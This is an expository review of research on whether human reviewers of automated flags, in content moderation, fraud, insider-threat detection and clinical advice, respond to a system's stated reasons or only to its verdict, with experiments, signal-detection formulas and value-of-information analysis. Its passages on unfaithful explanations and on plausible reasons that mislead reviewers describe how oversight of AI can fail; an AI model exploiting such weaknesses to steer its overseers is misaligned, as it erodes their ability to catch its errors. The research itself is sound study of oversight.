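# How human reviewers weigh the stated reasons behind automated alerts and recommendations

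## What a reviewer is shown: the flag, the verdict and the reasons

In human review of automated flags, software picks out cases that may call for action, such as a post that may break a site's rules, a card payment that may be fraud, or a prescription that may harm the patient. A person then looks at each case and decides. Content moderators, fraud analysts, pharmacists and security staff work this way, and the software often gives them a reason along with the flag. Researchers disagree about whether reviewers weigh that reason or respond only to the system's conclusion and barely notice the reason.

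The disagreement matters because organisations count on the person to catch the system's mistakes. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that putting a person into a workflow does not by itself produce oversight of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The person also needs to know what the system can do, see what it did, have real control over it and be able to step in early enough. A stated reason is one attempt to supply some of that knowledge.

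A flag, or alert, is an automated system's notice that a case needs a person's attention. The verdict is only the system's conclusion about the case, such as "violates policy", and the stated reason is the justification shown with it. Case evidence is whatever the reviewer can inspect about the case without the system's help. Reviewers accept a verdict when their final decision agrees with it and override it when they decide against it. They show over-reliance when they accept wrong verdicts and under-reliance when they override correct ones.

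### From detection to the queue

On a large platform, software screens a post before any moderator sees it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether the content is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. According to *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional moderators at Snapchat, social media companies immediately remove what their systems flag with high confidence, while people judge the remaining violations and the posts that users report. A post that reads "immigrants are parasites", an example from the study, might therefore never reach a person. Reviewers get the less certain flags, so they should expect more wrong verdicts in the queue than the system's overall accuracy would suggest.

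Software also decides which reviewer sees the post and how soon. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes a system that routes posts by language and subject expertise, then ranks them, giving higher priority for possible offline harm and viral spread. Each reviewer works through an assigned queue and judges each post individually, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

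Reddit leaves much of its moderation to volunteers. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a moderation queue with three main sources: user reports, Reddit's own spam detection, and AutoModerator, which matches posts against patterns each community writes. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Android Authority, 2026) covers a newer source, Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether suspected violations go to review or are removed automatically. Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities by August 2026.

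### Four things on the screen

When a reviewer opens the post, the screen can show a verdict, a score, a stated reason and the case evidence. The help pages of Khoros, a vendor of online-community software, describe a queue that shows the verdict and the score together in one column, as in "Spam (90%)" or "Acceptable (60%)". The analysis behind the verdict opens only when the moderator clicks an icon, so a moderator can see the verdict without reading the reason for it.

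A score shows how confident the system is but not why, though it is easy to mistake for a reason. Whether "90%" means that nine in ten such posts are spam depends on how well the vendor has matched scores to outcomes, which the moderator cannot tell from the screen. Studies of the effect of reasons have to hold the score constant, because a reviewer may see a high score and relax without reading further.

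The evidence in a case includes much more than the post. In Reddit's older interface, moderators see the text, the author, the number of reports and little else. In the newer one, a click opens a panel with the report reasons and excerpts of the surrounding discussion, and another click brings up the author's history in the community. Even so, most of the 110 moderators whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed in 2025 said they regularly left the queue to look into the conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions. To check a verdict properly, a reviewer often has to look outside the queue, and one who doesn't can rely only on what the queue shows.

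### The forms a reason takes

The simplest stated reason is the rule that the post allegedly breaks. On one of the screens Calabrese and colleagues tested, moderators saw the post beside a description of a policy rule. For the example post, this could be a rule against dehumanising people by comparing them to insects. The description is the same for every post flagged under that rule.

A rule also has more parts than its name suggests. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderation, splits policies into conditions on the content, conditions on the context and justifications that can change another rule's effect. One rule may apply only once another is satisfied, and an exception may cancel a prohibition. A journalist who quotes "immigrants are parasites" to condemn it meets the content condition but may well fall under an exception. If the system cites only the rule, the moderator has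 to guess whether the system considered the exception.

Highlighting marks parts of the case evidence itself. Another screen in the Snapchat study would tag "immigrants" as the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. Meta's *Training review teams* lists a simpler tool that highlights slurs and dangerous organisations according to region. This kind of highlight helps a reviewer find the word, but it need not be related to the score that sent the post to the queue. For images, the equivalent is a box or heat map over a region, such as a weapon in a photograph or a shadow on a chest X-ray.

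A ranked list of factors suits cases made of many small signals. A fraud alert might list a new device, then a foreign merchant, then an amount far above the customer's average. For moderation, *Decoding the Rule Book*, by Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, takes a similar approach, using past moderation data from Reddit communities to build score tables of expressions associated with removal. A system could show the top-scoring expressions in a flagged post as its reasons.

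Similar past cases let the reviewer compare a new case with earlier ones. Next to the example post, a system could display three earlier posts that likened a group of people to vermin, along with what moderators decided about each. The reviewer then has to work out which similarities matter.

The newest form is a written rationale from a language model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that handle easy cases quickly and automatically, and write reasons to help human experts with hard ones, where values conflict or intent is unclear. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) prints sample rationales from a model choosing between posts that used the same racial slur. In one, the model called a post a direct attack on the perceived race of some referees and dismissed the author's frustration with a sports call as irrelevant to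 the severity. In another, it judged that a post was not the hate-motivated behaviour the policy targets. Both read like competent policy argument, but a model can write equally fluent reasons for a wrong verdict.

Placebic reasons have the form of a reason but give no information about the case. An example is "Flagged because it may violate our guidelines."

### Correct reasons and faithful reasons

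A stated reason is correct if it is true of the case and relevant to the decision, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the verdict. Suppose the system tags "are parasites" in a post about immigrants as a dehumanising comparison. The tag is correct, and it is also faithful if the classifier's score came from that phrase. But the classifier may have learned to give a high score to any post with the word "immigrants", because so many hateful posts in its training data contained it. The tag is then correct but unfaithful, and the same classifier will also flag "immigrants can register at the town hall". If the stated reason were "contains the word *immigrants*", it would be faithful but not correct, because using that word is no ground for removal. A reason is neither correct nor faithful if it cites a threat of violence when the post contains no threat and the score came from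 something else.

Reviewers can check whether a stated reason is correct against the case evidence, but they usually can't check whether it is faithful to how the system reached its verdict. A correct but unfaithful reason gives them good grounds for the current decision but makes them wrongly confident about the next one. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a correct reason. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately paired a real violation with a wrong explanation in a tenth of their test posts.

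Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined faithfulness in security software. An insider threat is a worker who misuses legitimate access, for instance by copying confidential files before leaving. The detectors in the study turn each worker's day into a text record, with profile lines (calendar, organisational and personality fields) and activity lines. A language model, trained on the days of workers with no recorded misuse, tries to predict the record token by token, a token being a word or part of one. The day's score measures how badly the model does:

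score = average over tokens of −log(probability the model gave the token, given the tokens before it)

In practice, an analyst receives alerts for the most unusual days. To explain these alerts, researchers look inside the model for features, or patterns of neuron activity. Angdembay selected five features that were more active on some insiders' days of misuse than on the days of workers with no misuse. An analyst who saw those features named beside an alert would naturally assume they caused it.

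The test removed the five features inside the model and measured the change. Across 1,362 days of misuse, the model's error in predicting the worker's behaviour rose by 4.41 thousandths of a nat per token (the nat is the unit of the score above), so the model did use the features. It did not use them more on days of misuse. Relative to a control edit that removed five other active features, the effect was 4.60 thousandths *smaller* on days of misuse than on matched normal days, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 9.43 smaller. Removing the five features also made the days of misuse score as more unusual, whereas removing whatever had made a day suspicious should make it score as less unusual.

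Part of the score depended on who the worker was. Angdembay measured how often an insider's days of misuse scored higher than the same person's normal days, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.684 for the full score, 0.851 for the activity lines alone and 0.523 for the profile lines alone. When Angdembay attached another worker's profile to a day, the model's error on identical behaviour rose. In an exploratory analysis with only five insiders, using a different comparison group also replaced many of the selected features.

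Even the test of faithfulness rests on a choice. The control edit should resemble the removal as closely as possible while sparing the features, and "closely" requires a metric, a rule for how much a change in each neuron counts. Angdembay's tipping radius estimates how far the metric must move before the difference between removal and control disappears:

r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖₁

Here θ is the difference, and c contains the rates at which θ changes with the weight on each neuron. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the radius was at most 18% of the distance between two standard metrics, and a shift of that size removed at least 58% of the difference or reversed it. Random shifts of the same size mostly left the difference intact, so a routine robustness check would have missed the problem.

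The main detectors learned from simulated logs with scripted incidents, and the difference was often too small to measure on the trained detectors. The clearest results on the tipping radius came from general-purpose models. Angdembay studied no analysts, so the work addresses how valuable a reason can be but doesn't show what a reviewer would do with it.

### Two known biases, and why they leave the question open

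Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. Algorithm aversion is roughly the opposite, a tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Researchers have documented both, so we cannot assume that reviewers will always follow the verdict or always distrust it, regardless of the reasons given.

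Studies of automation bias typically compare people who have an automated aid with people who do not, and studies of algorithm aversion compare advice from a machine with advice from a human. Neither comparison shows how stated reasons affect a reviewer's decisions. Both biases concern how readily people accept a system's verdicts to begin with. A reviewer who accepts nearly every verdict might still accept fewer wrong ones when reasons are given, and a suspicious reviewer might be persuaded by the reasons or find something new in them to object to. To measure the effect of reasons, a researcher has to present the same verdicts with and without them and count acceptances separately for right and wrong verdicts.

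### Four predictions

There are four views of how reasons affect the number of right and wrong verdicts that reviewers accept. If reviewers follow the verdict, reasons change neither number. If reasons persuade reviewers regardless of merit, reviewers accept more of both. If reviewers use reasons to check the verdict, they accept more right verdicts and fewer wrong ones. If reasons mainly give reviewers grounds to overrule the system, reviewers accept fewer of both.

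To illustrate the differences, suppose that a system issues 100 verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that reviewers who are not shown reasons accept 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones.

| What adding reasons does | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons (starting point) | 72 | 10 |
| Little or nothing | 72 | 10 |
| Persuades | 76 | 14 |
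| Helps reviewers check | 76 | 6 |
| Gives grounds to overrule | 64 | 6 |

Reviewers who check still accept 82 verdicts in all, as they did before they had reasons. Reviewers who are persuaded by the reasons still make 82 correct decisions out of 100, but they now let through four more of the system's mistakes.

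## How to tell a response to reasons from a response to the verdict

When a moderator reads a stated reason and then accepts the verdict, the reason may have made no difference. She may have gone along with the verdict before reading the reason, or she may have read the post and reached the same conclusion on her own. Her decision looks the same in each case, so researchers vary what reviewers see and compare many decisions to tell the cases apart.

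*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an experiment with most of the useful comparisons. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the others. A simple classifier, which gives each word a weight, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each correct answer. A separate group of 80 people used each version of the screen, and each person judged 20 reviews after practising on three.

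### Adding a reason to the verdict

The simplest design randomly assigns people to see either the verdict alone or the same verdict with a reason, so a reliable difference between the groups' decisions comes from adding the reason. Lai and Tan's participants were right 61.9% of the time with the verdict alone and 72.5% of the time when the screen also highlighted the ten words that carried the most weight in the classifier, with darker shades for heavier words. Participants with no help were right 51.1% of the time, about chance level.

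A gain of more than ten points does not by itself show that people used the reasons. The highlights may have told participants something about the review, but they may also have made the classifier look more competent or simply slowed people down. Another group saw no highlights but was told that the classifier was about 87% accurate, and this group did slightly better still, at 74.6%. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the classifier was only 50% accurate. Those participants still accepted its verdicts more often than people who were given no figure, which suggests that extra text can raise acceptance even when its content is a warning. When the screen added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", acceptance fell by about ten points.

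The comparison group also needs to be chosen carefully. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field's methods in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* and recommend comparing reasons with a verdict that already comes with a confidence score, to keep the effect of the score out of the comparison.

### Showing the reason without the verdict

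Researchers can also withhold the verdict and test whether the reason alone helps people. Lai and Tan highlighted the heavily weighted words without showing whether they pointed to a genuine or a deceptive review, because that would have revealed the verdict. Accuracy was slightly higher than without help. Showing two similar past reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, made no statistically significant difference.

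Even the small gain from highlights may have depended on the practice round. One participant remembered that the deceptive practice review had the most highlighted uses of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that without such examples the highlights might not have helped.

This design measures how much people can learn from a reason when they have to rely on it, which may differ from how much they use it when they can also see the verdict. Someone who studies the highlights carefully may stop looking at them after seeing the verdict "deceptive". The verdict can also make the highlights more useful, because a highlighted "my" means little until the reader knows that the classifier counts it as evidence of deception. Many reasons can't be tested this way. For example, a written rationale arguing that a post attacks a protected group contains the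 verdict, and removing that part changes the reason.

### Keeping the verdict and changing the reason

Researchers test whether the content of a reason matters by keeping the verdict fixed and changing the reason. Lai and Tan did this with a version of the screen that highlighted ten words at random. Participants accepted 78.7% of verdicts with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones. The difference was statistically significant, so the choice of words had some effect. But acceptance was also significantly higher with random highlights than with the verdict alone, so at least part of the response to the real highlights would have occurred with any highlights.

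For written reasons, placebic text serves the same purpose as random highlighting. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested AI models as judges, but their two control texts would also suit studies of people. The image, question and proposed answer were kept the same throughout. One control, the vacuous text, is a placebic reason. The other, the mismatched text, explains a different item from the same field, so its style and vocabulary are right but it doesn't fit the case.

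In a moderation queue, for example, the system might flag "immigrants are parasites" as hateful. The vacuous control would add, "We have assessed this post carefully against our standards." The mismatched control would add a detailed rationale about a threat to a referee. Moderators who respond only to the verdict will accept it equally often with either text or with none. Those persuaded by any text that looks like a reason will accept more verdicts with the vacuous text than without it. Moderators who read the content should hesitate at the mismatched rationale.

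That hesitation would show only that they noticed an obvious mismatch. In real use, a wrong reason usually concerns the right post and sounds sensible. To test whether moderators catch it, a researcher has to vary the correctness of the reason and of the verdict separately, as Calabrese and colleagues did at Snapchat when they paired real violations with wrong explanations. If every wrong verdict comes with a bad reason and every right verdict with a good one, the researcher can't tell whether moderators spotted the error from the reason or from the post.

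### Recording decisions before and after the advice

All of these designs share a problem that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe. A person who agrees with a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake unaided. If so, counting the agreement as over-reliance attributes the person's own error to the system's influence.

Researchers can ask people for a decision, show them the advice, and then ask again. They can then count how often people abandon a wrong first answer after seeing a right verdict, and how often they keep a right first answer after seeing a wrong verdict. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) takes a similar approach and treats reliance as the case-by-case difference between decisions made with and without AI support.

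When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a fraud analyst thinks a payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. The system estimates 80%, and she revises her estimate to 45%. Her weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.3. She would score 0 if she ignored the system and 1 if she adopted its figure. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) applied this formula to drug doses that intensive-care doctors chose before and after seeing an AI recommendation.

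The formula gives no value when the first answer already equals the advice, so it misses cases where a reason makes the analyst more certain of what she already believed. It becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, an analyst who moves from 79% to 82% after advice of 80% scores 3. The formula also doesn't measure whether the advice deserved to be followed. A weight of 0.3 is too low if the advice was good and too high if it was bad, so the researcher has to report weights for good and bad advice separately.

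When the verdict and the reason appear together, the weight measures the response to both. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the weights of a group that sees reasons with those of a group that doesn't. They can also show the verdict first and the reason second, and record an answer after each. If the analyst moves from 30% to 45% after the verdict and to 60% after the reason, her total weight is 0.6, and half of it comes from the change after the reason. The drawback is that someone asked for a third answer may feel that the researcher expects another change.

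Giving a first answer can also change the behaviour under study. A person who has worked through a case and committed to an answer knows more about it than a moderator who sees the verdict straight away, and may be more reluctant to back down. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets and found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. One dataset came from an experiment in which some participants answered before seeing a prediction of whether an offender would be rearrested, and others answered after. Researchers can measure how much the first answer matters by testing both orders.

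### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Whichever design they use, researchers need a measure that separates better judgement from a greater willingness to agree with the system. The table uses invented results for 100 flags, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. It shows how reviewers might perform when they see only the verdict, and three ways that adding reasons could change their performance.

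| | Right verdicts accepted (of 70) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct decisions | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 56 | 18 | 74 | 68 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Reasons persuade | 63 | 23 | 86 | 70 | 0.55 | −1.00 |
| Reasons help reviewers check | 63 | 9 | 72 | 84 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Reasons give grounds to overrule | 42 | 11 | 53 | 61 | 0.59 | +0.04 |

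A decision is correct if the reviewer accepts a right verdict or overrides a wrong one. Checking raises correct decisions from 68 to 84, the only real improvement in the table, but a manager who tracked only total acceptance would miss it because acceptance falls from 74 to 72. The manager would notice the large rise in acceptance under persuasion, which adds only two correct decisions.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well an observer tells a signal from noise and how readily the observer reports one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. Here the signal is a right verdict, and accepting counts as reporting it. Let H be the share of right verdicts that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

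d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 0.25 for 0.6 and about 0.84 for 0.8. With the verdict alone, H is 56/70, or 0.8, and F is 18/30, or 0.6. This gives a d′ of 0.59 and a c of −0.55.

The first measure, d′, is discrimination, which is 0 when a reviewer accepts right and wrong verdicts equally often and rises as the two rates move apart. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold, which is negative when the reviewer leans towards accepting and positive when the reviewer leans towards overriding. In the table, persuasion lowers the threshold and overruling raises it, but neither changes discrimination much. Only checking improves discrimination, which roughly triples.

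Persuasion still produces two more correct decisions because most verdicts are right. A reviewer who accepted everything without reading would also make 70 correct decisions. If the system were right only half the time, the same acceptance rates would give 60 correct decisions with the verdict alone and about 57 with persuasion. A study that counts correct decisions can therefore make persuasive reasons look helpful if its system is very accurate.

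Reviewers can be right to change their threshold for seeing a problem in response to the system's verdict. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best policy for someone working with an alerting system is to use a lower threshold when there is an alert than when there is none. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reports that people in earlier studies adjusted their thresholds too little. Some reviewers should therefore give the system's verdict more weight than they do.

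But leaning further can help only a little when discrimination is poor. If both kinds of error matter equally, reviewers with a d′ of 0.59 can make at most about 71 correct decisions in this example, even with the ideal threshold. The ranking changes if accepting a wrong verdict does five times as much harm as overriding a right one. The total harm is then 104 units with the verdict alone, 122 with persuasion, 52 with checking and 83 with overruling. Reviewers who overrule more now do less harm than those who see only the verdict, although they make fewer correct decisions.

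In Lai and Tan's study, participants with real highlights accepted 78.7% of verdicts and were right 72.5% of the time. Because the classifier is right about 87% of reviews, these figures imply that participants accepted about 79% of its right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.2. They could barely tell when the classifier was wrong, and did well mostly because they agreed with an accurate classifier. Consistent with this, Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between acceptance of right and wrong verdicts in the group with real highlights, although they did find one in the group with random highlights.

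Later work with the same measures showed no general advantage from adding reasons to advice. Berger and colleagues compared advice alone with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations, from four datasets including Lai and Tan's. They found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or threshold.

Berger and colleagues count acceptance only in cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed. Putting their pooled rates of 34% and 20% into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which describes people who are reluctant to take advice. The same people would look much more accepting if the count included all the cases where they agreed from the start. Thresholds from different studies can't be compared until it is clear which cases each study included.

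### What time, gaze and self-reports add

Decisions show whether a reason changed the outcome, but not how. Viewing time is the easiest clue to collect, but it is hard to interpret. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw similar past reviews without a verdict took longest, at 14.4 minutes on average, because they had two more reviews to read each time. They did not do significantly better than people with no help. The fastest group, at 8.3 minutes, saw the verdict with the classifier's accuracy and scored highest. Very short times are more informative. If the reason opens only on a click, as in the Khoros queue, a moderator who never clicks cannot have weighed it.

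Eye tracking helps distinguish the two responses by recording where people look. Nagendran and colleagues fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward. The AI screen showed a safe or an unsafe dose recommendation with four kinds of explanation. Unsafe recommendations drew an average of 962 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, to the screen, compared with 704 for safe ones. Almost all the extra fixations fell on the recommendation, with no clear increase for any of the explanations. The doctors apparently noticed that something was wrong but did not turn to the explanations to find out what. With so few doctors, though, the study could have missed a real difference. All four explanations also appeared at once, so the study doesn't show how any of them would have worked alone.

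A more direct sign of checking is how often the eyes move between the advice and the case evidence. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured this in 56 medical students and doctors who looked for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Each judged 24 images, six of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. Half the participants could open a card that named the part of the image to inspect and the signs to look for there. When the recommendation was wrong, participants with the card switched more often between the recommendation and the X-ray and spent longer looking at the X-ray.

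Reviewers who check a verdict should behave in this way. But the card told people where to look, so some of the extra looking may have been people following its instructions. Eye tracking also doesn't measure what a person concluded from the image. A doctor can look back at an X-ray five times and still accept the wrong answer, so studies that use eye tracking also need to count how many right and wrong verdicts people accept.

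Self-reports are a poor guide to what people did. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much they looked at it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations slightly more often, but the correlation was only 0.26, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 7% of the variation in use. People who consulted the underlying evidence reported less reliance on the AI, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A drop in reported trust may therefore mean that reviewers are doing their job. Comments like this one help explain patterns in reviewers' decisions, but a trust questionnaire is not a substitute for measuring those decisions.

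### How much weight a reason deserves

If reviewers respond to the verdict and not to the reason, that may or may not be an error. Probability theory provides a standard. An ideal reviewer first estimates how likely the verdict is to be right, given the verdict itself and the case evidence. The reason then deserves weight only for what it adds:

odds after the reason = odds before × (chance of seeing this reason if the verdict is right / chance of seeing it if the verdict is wrong)

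The chance of seeing a given reason when the verdict is right and the chance of seeing it when the verdict is wrong both have to take into account what the reviewer already knows. Suppose a moderator knows only that 70% of the system's spam verdicts are right, so the odds that a verdict is right are 7 to 3. The system's stated reason is that the author has posted the same link in 40 other threads. If this reason accompanies 60% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones, it triples the odds to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%.

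Suppose the moderator had already opened the author's history and seen the 40 posts. She would learn nothing new from the reason, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change. She would lose nothing by ignoring the reason. A study in which reasons have no effect is evidence of careless reviewing only if the reasons contained information the reviewers lacked.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turned this standard into a way of evaluating explanations. The researcher first specifies the decision: the possible states of the world, the available actions and a score for each combination. For the hotel reviews, the states are genuine and deceptive, the action is to call the review one or the other, and a correct answer scores 1. The framework then imagines an ideal agent who knows how often each piece of information goes with each state and always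 takes the best action. The agent's average score with information V is:

R(V) = average over v of [the highest expected score of any action, given v]

An agent with no information about the individual case has to take the same action every time and scores R(∅). The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅).

Write X for the case evidence, Y for the verdict and Z for the explanation. The system computes the explanation from the evidence and the verdict, so an agent who has both gains nothing from it:

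R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

The proof rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information one already has can't improve the best possible decision. If the agent has everything the system used, neither the explanation nor the verdict can improve that decision. An explanation can still help real people, who may lack the time or skill to extract what the evidence contains. It can also give them new information when they can't see all the evidence, as when a fraud analyst has no access to the device data behind a flag.

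The framework compares three quantities. The theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from using the case evidence well. The human-complementary value, R(X) − R(A), is the part of that gain still missing from A, the decisions people make without the explanation. The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average score when a researcher adds the explanation. A small behavioural value would mean that people left useful information unused if the complementary value is large, or that they had little to use if it is also small.

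Guo and colleagues applied this to Lai and Tan's data. Participants' own decisions contained only about a fifth of the available value, so reasons could have helped a lot. On their own, the real highlights and the similar past reviews each contained between 40% and 50% of the total value. They also supplied between 26% and 39% of what people's decisions lacked.

The actual gains in accuracy over the verdict alone were 10 percentage points for real highlights (95% interval 7 to 13), 8 for similar reviews (4 to 11) and 7 for random highlights (3 to 10). Random highlights give a reader of the review no new information, so an ideal agent would gain nothing from them, yet participants gained seven points. They may have read more attentively, but the rise in acceptance suggests more simply that the highlights led them to agree more often with an accurate classifier. Only the remaining three points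 of the gain from real highlights could come from which words were highlighted, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap so much.

The benchmark is partly approximate. The data did not record which explanations participants had seen, so Guo and colleagues regenerated them from Lai and Tan's description. Every review is also unique, so an agent who memorised them all would score perfectly. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar reviews and checked that the result held for reviews not used to build it. A different grouping could change the estimates of how much there was to learn, but not the gains participants made.

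Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained, and showing them changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Researchers could have predicted this result from a trial run without explanations. Participants may have read every explanation carefully and still had no reason to change their answers.

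## The view that reviewers follow the verdict and reasons add little

A less charitable explanation for results like these is that reviewers rarely read the reasons. A fraud analyst with 300 payments in her queue can read "likely fraud" at a glance, but a list of six factors takes several seconds to read and longer to check. If each list takes her ten seconds, reading them all adds 50 minutes to her day. Suppose the system is right nine times in ten and she would otherwise accept every verdict. Reading the reasons can then improve at most 30 of her 300 decisions, and only if they help her find the system's errors, so a busy analyst could reasonably skip them.

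A reviewer checking a payment may still override the system because of something she sees in the payment itself. But if this view is right, she will accept the same verdicts whether they come with good reasons, poor reasons or none. In a milder version of the view, reasons have some effect, but much less than the verdict does.

### The same advice with and without reasons

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the larger tests with professionals. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors treated simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors set the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The advice came from AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of about 17,000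 patients.

After four practice cases, each doctor worked through 12 more under four conditions. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the screen also showed a chart of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

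The fluid dose differed from what doctors chose unaided by an average of 90 ml an hour with the AI's advice and 85 ml an hour with advice and an explanation. The vasopressor dose differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Seeing other doctors' doses led to somewhat smaller shifts that were not statistically significant. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on a case in every condition, so they can't have spent much extra time on the explanation.

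The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who gave higher ratings did not choose doses closer to the AI's, which fits the weak link between ratings and gaze in the group's 2024 eye-tracking study.

However, the explanation gave doctors little information. AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient came closest to the group's average. A doctor could learn from this list why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should get that dose. Several doctors said the features did not seem physiologically plausible. Doctors who read the list carefully might therefore have been no more influenced by it than doctors who skipped it.

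Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measures how much the advice changed doctors' decisions, not whether those changes were right. In radiology, accuracy can be checked. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus a heat map. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heat map added. The further gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

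*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for hospital shift planning. The participants were 12 ward managers and deputies and four nurses. The software suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when a shift had too many staff, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone used one version without reasons and another that gave a short reason for each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". They accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without reasons and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same, at 5.69 and 5.75 on a seven-point scale.

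Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants looked at different things when reasons were on the screen. The median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that participants treated the reasons as reassurance and checked the plan less. If so, reasons can make a review less thorough even when they don't change acceptance. But longer text takes longer to read, which would also shift some of the gaze. The researchers did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it is unclear whether the change in attention did any harm.

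Most participants said they liked the reasons, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice, but acceptance barely changed. Three participants never noticed the reasons.

### Whether people read the reasons

The layout may explain why three people overlooked some grey text. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found much more widespread inattention, partly by accident, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They paid online participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first chose based on the student's record, then saw an AI's prediction and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the prediction came alone, with highlighted entries in the record, with a bar chart or with a written explanation.

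To catch participants who weren't taking the task seriously, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to pick the wrong answer. Of those who saw it, 87% failed the test, though they had passed an ordinary attention check. Skimming did not seem to hurt their results. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for choices that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because the quick ones were on easier cases.

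The 87% needs careful reading because the hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People have little to gain from reading the AI's reasons for an answer they have just reached themselves. Across the experiment, participants took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The test therefore shows how people treat reasons for a conclusion they already hold. A moderator who has decided that a post is spam may likewise skip the reason for a spam flag, but read the reason closely when a flag surprises her.

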